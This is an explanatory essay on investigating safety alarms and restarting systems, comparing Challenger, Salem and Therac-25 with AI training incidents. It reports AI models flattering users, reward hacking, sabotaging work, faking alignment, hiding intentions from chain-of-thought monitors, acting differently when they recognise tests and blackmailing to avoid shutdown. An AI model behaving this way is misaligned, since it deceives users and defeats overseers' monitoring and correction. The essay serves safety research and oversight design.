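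Her account explains the waivers well. Marshall's records even included a handwritten note that the project manager could lift the constraint. Her account is less convincing on reporting. NASA required projects to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that managers at that level and above apparently did not know about this one. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the readiness review for Challenger contained no mention of the O-ring problem.

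NASA's later history supports Vaughan's emphasis on routine. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early. NASA still lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing, and staff had come to treat earlier foam strikes as a maintenance matter. If the problem had been a few reckless people, the changes in management should have mostly fixed it. NASA later moved authority over waivers to engineers outside the programme, because the person who waives a requirement should not also be responsible for meeting the schedule.

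### Good metrics and uneasy testers

AI developers face a similar choice when a model scores well on tests but some of the people who have used it have doubts. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update did well on most of the company's behaviour tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

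OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company weighed these doubts against the results and launched the update because trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

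The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. None of the launch tests was designed to measure sycophancy, and a trial that measures whether people like a model's answers may reward flattery. OpenAI suspects that one cause of the problem was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial measured much the same thing that training had encouraged, so the update would probably have done well whether or not it was sycophantic. The testers' impression was vague, but they had spent time with the model and were not judging it by its popularity.

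In fairness to OpenAI, those testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some tester probably has doubts about most updates, and OpenAI has not reported how often it launched despite such doubts and had no trouble, so outsiders cannot tell how strong a warning this was. But a delay would have done little harm, since users already had a working version. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, so testers' impressions can now serve as a tripwire even when the metrics look good.

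### Pausing by default

A project can decide in advance what happens when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real, rather than rely on tired staff to judge every alarm correctly. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted such a rule for its most serious alerts, those that indicate a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as a requirement to pause immediately after 30 minutes.

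Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If it meets both this target and its target for responding to alerts, a run that nobody can clear should stop within about an hour. On 19 July, the response took five and a half hours from the alert.

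The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers any use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between kinds of work. The estimate includes detecting danger and investigating it automatically, but not the additional burden of pauses.

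The rule's main benefit is that it puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F. As Vaughan recounts, managers at Marshall challenged the data, which did contain inconsistencies, and the engineers had no new figures. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke, although people at other sites agreed with the engineers and were preparing to cancel. The engineers lost because they could not prove that launching was dangerous. A rule like OpenAI's would have required the managers to prove that it was safe, so the same gaps in the data would have been a reason to wait.

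Hospital data also suggest that defaults matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports interception rates of 97% for mandatory alerts, 54% for warnings and 1% for reminders. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so some of the gap may reflect how serious the errors were. Even so, an alert that staff can ignore without consequence may have almost no effect.

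OpenAI's rule doesn't define "conclusively", and it lets the research team, which presumably wants the run to finish, help decide whether an alert is false. The model also keeps working during the half hour of checking. A project could instead pause the system before investigating, though it would lose up to 30 minutes for each false alarm. Pausing first would be better for systems that can do serious harm quickly, provided staff can resume the work cleanly.

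A model's chain of thought may help responders clear an alert, but Fortune notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that it doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. OpenAI told reporters that it designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there. Responders should still look for support in the model's actions and the network logs before accepting its innocent explanation.

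### Who may stop a run and what they must record

A 30-minute limit is of little use if the person on call has to find a manager before stopping anything. On-call staff should be able to stop a run on their own authority, and nobody should penalise them if the alarm turns out to be false. Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it. Vaughan describes a similar practice in her study of air traffic control. Controllers who cannot accept another plane into their airspace tell the colleague handing it over that they are "unable", and that colleague has to hold the plane. This causes stress and arguments, but controllers do it as a normal part of the job.

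Staff should copy the logs, the exact version of the model and the monitor's settings before anyone repairs or rebuilds the system, because cleaning up too early can destroy evidence even if the system has been paused. OpenAI's July rebuild, for example, erased the agents' message board.

Each dismissal also needs a written reason, because an investigator may later have to work out why staff ignored an alarm. A reason picked from a menu is often not enough. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, choosing a reason from a list each time. In 650 of those overrides (88%), the reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps, but they postpone the decision, and unless somebody checks that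 the clinician took them, the record shows only that the alert was dismissed.

NASA's waivers also had written reasons and signatures, but they didn't specify what would show that the reasoning was wrong. A useful dismissal record includes the evidence that the alarm was false, the name of the person who checked it, and what should happen next if that person is right, so that another alarm of the same kind reopens the question. The record should also include how many times staff have dismissed the same alarm. By the sixth time, someone outside the project should be making the decision.

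### When a quick dismissal is sound

Some alarms deserve a quick dismissal. Every stop delays useful work, including safety research, and long investigations of obvious errors leave staff less time for real dangers. Vaughan also points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle with anomalies on every mission. If NASA had grounded it for each one, it would never have flown. Large training runs are experimental too, and they produce plenty of strange but harmless behaviour.

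The earlier calculation gives a rough standard of proof. If missing a danger is 500 times as bad as stopping the system, dismissing an alarm is justified only when the probability of danger is below 1 in 500, or 0.2%. That probability starts at 4.5%, so staff need evidence that is about 24 times as likely to turn up in a safe run as in a dangerous one. An engineer probably has such evidence if she finds that the suspicious network traffic came from a scan she started herself, at that time and from that machine. The fact that most alarms are false doesn't count as part of this evidence, because the 4.5% already takes it into account.

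A record that a patient has tolerated a drug meets this standard because it bears directly on whether the patient is allergic. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* used such records to look for false alarms. An earlier dose without harm is weaker evidence when the danger is an occasional side effect, as it may be with the painkillers. The same distinction applies to AI systems. A log showing that an agent had permission to open a file explains an alarm about that file, but ten earlier runs without a disaster do not.

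If the same false alarm keeps returning, the project should repair the alarm. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, hospital staff found an alert meant for hospital admissions that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Correcting an error like that removes interruptions without hiding any danger. Removing alerts merely because staff ignore them is riskier, since a filter trained on past dismissals will also repeat the staff's mistakes. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE)* describes a machine-learning system that predicted which alerts doctors would override with 91–96% accuracy, and it cautions that some of the alerts filtered out might be important.

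The harm a wrong dismissal could do matters as much as the evidence. If an alarm concerns a model that might format a report badly, staff can dismiss it on a reasonable guess and correct the report later. If the model can reach other people's computers, staff may be unable to undo the damage. A quick dismissal is also easier to defend when someone predicted the behaviour in writing and explained why it was harmless. When engineers expect at most 0.090 inches of erosion and measure 0.171, they no longer understand the fault well enough to dismiss it.

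## Finding the cause before anything is switched back on

Investigators should be able to answer five questions before anyone restarts a stopped system:

1. What triggered the tripwire? Investigators need the exact sequence of events from the saved logs.
2. Why did it happen? The explanation should cover the whole sequence, and there should be evidence against the other likely explanations.
3. Does the same cause act elsewhere? Other models or machines may share a component, a training environment or a reward.
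4. Has it happened before without anyone noticing? Old records may contain the same pattern, which staff didn't know how to recognise at the time.
5. Did the stop mechanism work? Somebody may have stopped the system by hand after the automatic stop failed.

The question about the stop mechanism is easy to skip because everyone can see that the system has stopped. Staff at a nuclear plant in New Jersey missed that question in February 1983, and the mechanism failed again three days later.

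### Salem's unnoticed shutdown failure

A nuclear reactor's tripwire is a protection system that signals two circuit breakers to open when sensors detect a dangerous condition. If either breaker opens, control rods drop into the core and stop the reaction. Engineers call this a reactor trip. If the trip fails, the reactor can overheat and the core may melt.

On 22 February, the water in a steam generator at Salem Unit 1 fell too low and the protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. An electrical fault had already set off many alarms, and a supervisor had ordered a manual shutdown. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch, put it back and shut the reactor down at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Because the reactor stopped, nobody realised that the automatic shutdown had failed. Workers then restarted the plant, according to the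 Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

On 25 February, both breakers again failed to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds after the signal but took about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed. The company that ran the plant, Public Service Electric and Gas, discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, after questions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prompted company staff to look again at the computer's printout of events.

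That printout had contained the evidence for four days. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the company reviewed every shutdown but had no formal procedure for these reviews. The staff who would have read the printout were not familiar with details such as the timing of its entries. The NRC also found that the company responded when outsiders pointed out problems but was weak at finding them itself.

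### Repairs that missed the cause

Breakers at Salem's second reactor had failed before. In August 1982, one failed a routine test, and staff replaced a coil. On 6 January 1983, a breaker at the same reactor failed to open on a real signal. The company blamed dirt and corrosion. A representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervised as staff cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachment that makes the breaker open. Staff did the same to all the breakers at Unit 1, so the company had considered whether the cause could affect the other reactor. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

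The January investigation had not gone far enough. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed. Staff had also classified the January work as unrelated to safety, so no quality reviewer checked it. The NRC's *Issue 75* lists two bulletins and a circular, the first from 1977, in which the agency had already told plants about closely related problems.

After the February failures, the NRC identified six possible contributors, including wear, dirt and corrosion from improper lubrication in January. The January repair may therefore have helped cause the next failure.

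The company's response to the second failure also made the investigation harder. Staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and nobody could make those fail again. The remaining one was damaged before investigators could inspect it. Lubricating the parts may have been a sensible repair, but doing it before finding the cause removed the best chance of reproducing the fault.

The NRC never identified a single cause with certainty. It thought several factors had combined, and that wear was the most probable. It still accepted new attachments as a basis for restarting, because every factor on its initial list developed with age and a new part would probably work properly. Uncertainty about the cause need not rule out a restart if the repair addresses every plausible cause.

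Investigators have to keep looking for possible causes, though. Laboratory staff working for the NRC later found a breaker that needed 38 ounces of force to open, when Westinghouse's limit for a new one was 31. A new attachment would not have corrected that, so the company had to measure the force on the breakers before startup.

### The post-trip review

In July 1983, the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, to every company that operated a US reactor or was applying to. (An ATWS is a disturbance during which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.) The agency asked for programmes to ensure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". Companies had 120 days to report under oath on how far they complied.

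NRC staff read the first replies and combined their best features into guidelines, which they set out in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*. The guidelines contain four restart criteria, and each has a fairly direct equivalent for an AI project:

| NRC criterion | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The team has found the root cause and the sequence of events | Logs and experiments explain why the model acted as it did |
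| Staff have taken near-term action to remedy the cause | Engineers have changed the training, model or safeguard responsible |
| The major safety systems responded within specified limits | The monitor, the pause and the network limits worked as designed |
| The review has uncovered no new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected | A search of past runs has found no wider pattern |

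If a plant fails any of these criteria, an independent committee has to assess the event. The check on safety systems would have exposed the failure of 22 February, since it covers how the shutdown happened as well as whether the reactor stopped. The check for an unexpectedly frequent cause should have made staff take the failures in August and January more seriously.

The guidelines also specify two reviewers. A manager at shift supervisor level or above leads the review and has the authority to obtain any data and staff it needs. The other reviewer is a shift technical adviser or an engineer trained in how reactors behave during disturbances. Both must agree to a restart, and if either objects, the plant stays shut until the committee has reviewed the event. An engineer who is uneasy about the evidence can therefore stop the restart without first persuading the manager.

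Plants must be able to record, recall and display enough data to diagnose a shutdown before restarting. Reviewers compare the data with the plant's safety analysis and, where possible, with similar past events. Plants must also preserve the physical evidence that an independent assessor would need.

Salem's procedure lets the operations manager approve a restart if the cause is clear and all the equipment worked as designed. Otherwise, a committee reviews the investigation and the plant's general manager decides. The weakness of the faster route is that staff can misjudge whether a case is simple. On 22 February, they would probably have called the cause clear, since a low water level explained why the reactor needed to shut down. The NRC therefore asked for an instrument specialist to read the printout after every reactor trip before the plant restarted, at least until the operating staff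 had more training.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Unlike Salem's staff, who failed to notice that something had gone wrong, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) knew that patients had been hurt but looked for the cause in the wrong place. AECL made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied on software for many of its safety functions. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which was pieced together from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

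The machine's design made it easy to restart treatment without changing anything. When the computer detected a fault during treatment, it either suspended the treatment or only paused it. After a pause, the operator could resume from the console with the patient still on the table and without knowing what the fault was.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL decided that a small switch had failed. Its first repair was to change that switch, and in September it told users that the machine was safer. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a position sensor on the turntable, a rotating part of the machine, and Canadian regulators asked for more hardware safeguards and for software changes. In December, the machine overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington.

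AECL had reason to look for a broken part first, because its 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors on the assumption that extensive testing had already reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no explanation of the number.

In the next case, investigators stopped looking when they could not find a cause. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, AECL said an overdose was impossible and suggested the hospital might have an electrical problem. Nobody could find an electrical problem, and the machine went back into service on 7 April. Four days later, it overdosed another patient.

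Ruling out an electrical problem should have made people more suspicious of the machine. Suppose engineers had thought an electrical problem and a fault in the machine equally likely, and their checks would have found an electrical problem 80% of the time if there was one. If the checks found nothing, the probability of a fault in the machine would rise from 50% to 83% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). The machine was restarted unchanged, even though the injury was still unexplained.

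AECL could have learned from its own records that there had been earlier accidents. It had investigated the Hamilton accident in the summer of 1985, and a patient in Georgia had sued it that October. Yet it told both the Yakima clinic and the Tyler hospital that there had been no other incidents, so each had to assess its accident as though it were the first.

After the second Tyler overdose, engineers found a software error. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error but had hurt nobody because its hardware safeguards limited the consequences. A lack of injuries from a related machine therefore doesn't show that it is free of the fault.

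The second Yakima overdose happened in January 1987, while AECL and the US Food and Drug Administration were still revising the plan to correct the machine. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it was discovered had not made the machine safe, because in complex software "there will always be another bug". They recommend addressing the organisational and technical conditions behind the accidents as well as the error that triggered each one.

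That advice could be followed indefinitely, because every cause has causes of its own. A project can stop when it has a repair that would still protect people if the next fault took a different form. AECL's changed switch would not have protected patients from a different fault, but its eventual redesign included hardware safeguards to prevent an overdose whatever the software did.

### Causes that nobody wrote

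AECL's engineers could find the error because it was in code that a programmer had written. A trained model usually has no faulty line of code to find, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by an engineer. Investigators have to infer the cause from how the project trained the model.

Investigators can start with the tasks and data. In March 2025, OpenAI described an agent that discovered, during training, two reward hacks affecting nearly all its training environments. The weakness lay in the environments, so inspecting the model alone would not have revealed it. Investigators can also check whether episodes containing the unwanted behaviour earned higher rewards than similar episodes without it, which would mean that training was teaching the behaviour.

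Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same test on each one can show roughly when the behaviour began, and investigators can then look at what changed around that time. This narrows the search but rarely identifies the cause, because several things may have changed between two checkpoints.

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to repeat the training without it and see whether the behaviour still appears. This is expensive, especially for a large model, so developers may have to settle for an unconfirmed explanation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

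### OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders, language models whose scores help set the reward in RL, had by mistake been able to read the chain of thought, and that it had investigated the error. Its policy is to keep the chain of thought out of grading so that models do not learn to hide their intentions in it.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a model's chain of thought (CoT) is graded during reinforcement learning (RL). It found that this had happened accidentally by using the system to scan past training runs, so nobody had to wait for a model to misbehave. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are records of the model's attempts at tasks. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences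 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses what OpenAI did after finding the error.

The new system should help OpenAI to catch the error in future runs, and Redwood thinks it may reliably solve this particular problem. It can't undo anything that the affected models had already learned. To judge whether those models were still safe to use, OpenAI had to find out whether the grading had changed them, and it did so in several ways:

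- It compared graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that could not. Access made no easily measurable difference to the rewards.
- It tracked a score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.
- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
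- It ran experiments in which it deliberately graded chains of thought. The properties it measured did not change substantially, even though all but one of the experiments graded more samples than the error had affected in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the grading was unlikely to have done much damage. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The tests make a large effect unlikely, and the repeated training is particularly good evidence for GPT-5.4 Instant.

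Redwood was still concerned about an effect too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, if GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down only those trajectories, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this kind.

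The comparison of graders could not rule this out. Redwood estimates that two graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree in about 3% of cases because their instructions differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect from reading the reasoning. The number of relevant examples could also be large. A rate of 0.1% within 1.5% of trajectories is 15 in every million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, which would correspond to a rate of 1%.) Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case even 15 in a million would be about 150 million tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish the scale of its training, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the pressure was.

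Redwood wanted experiments on the specific danger, such as tests of whether grading makes a model stop mentioning bad intentions that it already mentions only rarely. It also asked how much the reward changed on average when graders could see the model's reasoning, relative to the normal variation in rewards. That would be more informative than how often graders agree, because it directly measures the pressure on the model.

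The strength of the case also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found the evidence reasonable if OpenAI's unexplained statements are true, but not convincing to someone who suspects the company of reporting selectively. Before publishing, OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. This is a good reason to have outsiders review an investigation while the company can still fill the gaps.

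The review also describes other ways the same harm could occur. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that hides its intentions even if nobody graded its own chain of thought. Rewards for a model's final answers can also affect how it reasons. Redwood thinks either of these could matter more than the accidental grading. If so, stopping the grading would fix the error OpenAI found without fully protecting its ability to monitor its models.

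### Repeated errors at Anthropic

Anthropic repeatedly made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* first describes Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed to grading, apparently because staff had no clear policy on avoiding it. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of its training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

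Opus 4.6 therefore had both technical errors. Anthropic found and reported the one that affected less than 0.01% of samples, but the one that affected about 8% went unnoticed until later. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first discovery, at least enough to prevent further exposure of the chain of thought.

A simple audit would probably have found the larger error. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of all the graders' inputs contained the model's reasoning, the chance of seeing none in 100 samples would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, so a project also needs checks aimed at influential stages such as the end of training. Either way, whoever reads the samples has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be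 there.

Redwood also proposes a test that can run automatically on many samples. Engineers change only the chain of thought in a training record and regrade it. If the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning is affecting the grade. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculative, but estimates that noticing the error should have taken a few person-hours and building a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks.

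Anthropic relied little on chains of thought in its case that the models were safe, so protecting the chains of thought was not a top priority. Redwood doesn't treat the mistakes as typical of the company's safety work. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own chains of thought out of training, but OpenAI's later disclosure showed that this praise was partly mistaken. Until OpenAI scanned its past runs, the absence of known errors was weak evidence that none had occurred.

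## Repairing the fault instead of teaching the system to pass

Once investigators have a likely cause, engineers have to remove it, usually by training the model further. The model may learn to pass the test but keep the fault if they train it on the scenarios that tripped the alarm, which are the most obvious training material.

### Why training favours a token fix

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves its score. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 100 test conversations and engineers penalise every lie. The model could reach a perfect score by becoming honest, by becoming honest only in conversations that look like the test, or by lying in ways that the grader misses. All three changes earn the same score, so the penalty doesn't favour honesty over the other two.

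Hiding the fault may also take a smaller change than removing it. A tendency to deceive can affect a model's behaviour in thousands of situations, and a repair has to correct the behaviour in all of them. To pass the test, the model only has to change its behaviour in the situations the test covers. Once it passes, there is no penalty left to push it to change further, even if the fault remains.

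A programmer can make the same mistake with ordinary software by writing a patch that handles only the inputs in the failed test, but a colleague who reads the patch can see how narrow it is. Narrow and broad repairs to a model both look like small changes to billions of numbers, so engineers have to judge them by how the model behaves in situations the failed test didn't cover.

### What a passed retest is worth

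Let q be the chance that the repair removes the fault, and h the chance that a model which still has the fault passes the retest. Assume that a sound model always passes. Then

P(sound given pass) = q / (q + (1 − q)h)

If half of 100 repairs remove the fault (q = 0.5), the 50 sound models will all pass the retest. If engineers designed the repairs without using the test, 10 of the 50 faulty models might also pass (h = 0.2), so 50 of the 60 passing models, or 83%, would be sound. If the engineers trained the models on the test, nearly every faulty model might pass (h = 0.95). On average, 47.5 faulty models would then pass alongside the 50 sound ones, and a passing model would have a 51% chance of being sound, barely higher than the 50% chance before the retest.

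These values are invented, and a real project won't know h exactly. Engineers could estimate it by training similar faults into copies of the model, repairing the copies in the same way, and counting how many of the still-faulty copies pass the test.

### Selecting on a test and training on it

A project can train on a test, using failures to change the model, or select on it, discarding a model that fails and trying a different repair. A March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that only selection preserves the value of a pass. In its example, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by can look up the translation and claim the money.

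The post also gives a numerical example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model. Its test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails needs only a tiny change to pass. If the developer penalises failures during training, the chance that the finished model is aligned probably stays near 10%. The post presents this estimate as intuition, because nobody can be sure what path the training would take. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the chance rises to 50%, because out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones.

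Selection is expensive, though, because only 18 of those 100 models pass. The developer would have to train five or six on average to get one it could keep. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, notes that an organisation may be willing to discard only a few costly runs. The ideas may also share a weakness because the same people came up with them, in which case each failure should lower confidence in the next attempt. Selection also helps little when the test is weak. The original post acknowledges that if 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%.

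The reply's main argument is that training on a test can improve the model, raising q, as well as weaken the test, raising h. With h = 0.95, q would have to rise from 50% to about 83% before a pass justified as much confidence as it did when engineers kept the test out of training. That might happen early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake its answers and its values may still be easy to shape. But the project would need evidence that q had risen, and the test it trained on can no longer provide much.

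### Penalising what a model writes

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried training against a monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Their model had learned to cheat on coding tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the first model's actions.

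The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the agent lost reward when it wrote about cheating. A small amount of this training produced an agent that was more capable and better behaved. With more training, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intentions in the reasoning that the monitor checked. The coding tasks still rewarded cheating, so the penalty left the cause in place, and the developers lost a good way to detect it. The experiment covers one kind of model on coding tasks, so it can't show how much of this training would have the same effect on other models or tasks.

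*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a better outcome with a different kind of detector. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is producing something harmful. The researchers used probes to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to be less harmful and a 14-billion-parameter model to be more honest. When they left the probe fixed, the models quickly learned to evade it and kept the unwanted behaviour. When they refitted the probe after every training step, harmful answers fell and honesty improved. A new probe could also detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well after training as before.

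A fixed probe keeps checking for the same pattern, whereas a refitted one can adjust each time the model's internal activity shifts. The result is good evidence against a blanket rule that developers should never train on a detector. It doesn't show that penalising bad reasoning would be safe, because the probes were applied to internal activity and Baker's monitor to text. Oddly, the repaired models often treated a harmful request as a harmless one instead of refusing it. When a user asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". That answer is harmless, but a project would want to know how the model responds to a harmful request that it can't easily misread as harmless.

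### Safety training in the wrong setting

A repair can also fail because it covers only some of the situations where the fault appears. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about reward hacks and then trained it on coding environments from the company's production systems. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept its training.

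The team then gave the model standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats, and its misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. A project that retested only with chats would have declared the model repaired. A test can resemble the training too closely to reveal much, even if the model has never seen the questions.

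*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked for MacDiarmid's team: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate hacking with malice. The technique cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

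In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the underlying effect with openly available models. They consistently produced reward hacking, but the wider misbehaviour appeared less consistently. How far reward hacking spreads into other misconduct therefore seems to depend on the model and the training. The separate finding about chat training still rests mainly on Anthropic's own experiment.

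In related, smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The malicious answers almost vanished on the standard questions. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the insecure code, the model gave malicious ones 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that cue. GPT-4o without this additional training gave none.

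That repair removed most, but not all, of the fault. Mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones was much less effective. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation showed almost no misbehaviour on the standard questions but gave malicious answers 22% of the time when the cue was present. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31%. Inoculation prompting also left hidden misbehaviour, but less of it when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

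These were small experiments with deliberately bad data, and none of them used reinforcement learning. But they show why engineers need to know the cause before they can choose a useful retest. An engineer who knows that insecure code caused the problem can test the model in a coding format, which would probably never occur to someone who knows only that the model gave malicious answers.

### Fewer covert actions and more awareness of tests

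In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding important information. They then tested this repair in more than 180 environments that differed from the training. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

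After training, the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

Suppose a repaired model recognises 90% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the situations it classifies as real. Its measured rate would be 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%. Its rate in real use would be 4%, ten times as high, if it never misclassified real work as a test. The repair would still have helped, since 4% is well below 13%, but a restart authority who relied on the measured rate would badly underestimate the remaining danger. Using more test environments doesn't solve this problem if the model can recognise them all as tests.

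### How Anthropic repaired blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several attempts to repair this in Claude. The first was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the failed test. After training on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to act unethically, its average failure rate across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its ethical reasoning in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

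Training on similar scenarios improved results on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits, which covered a broader range of conduct. A project watching only the tests would have thought the repair had worked. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with some of this training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

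The team had more success training Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These conversations were quite different from the test, in which Claude itself had to decide what to do. The training achieved the same improvement on the blackmail tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its written principles more closely, the failure rate was 19%.

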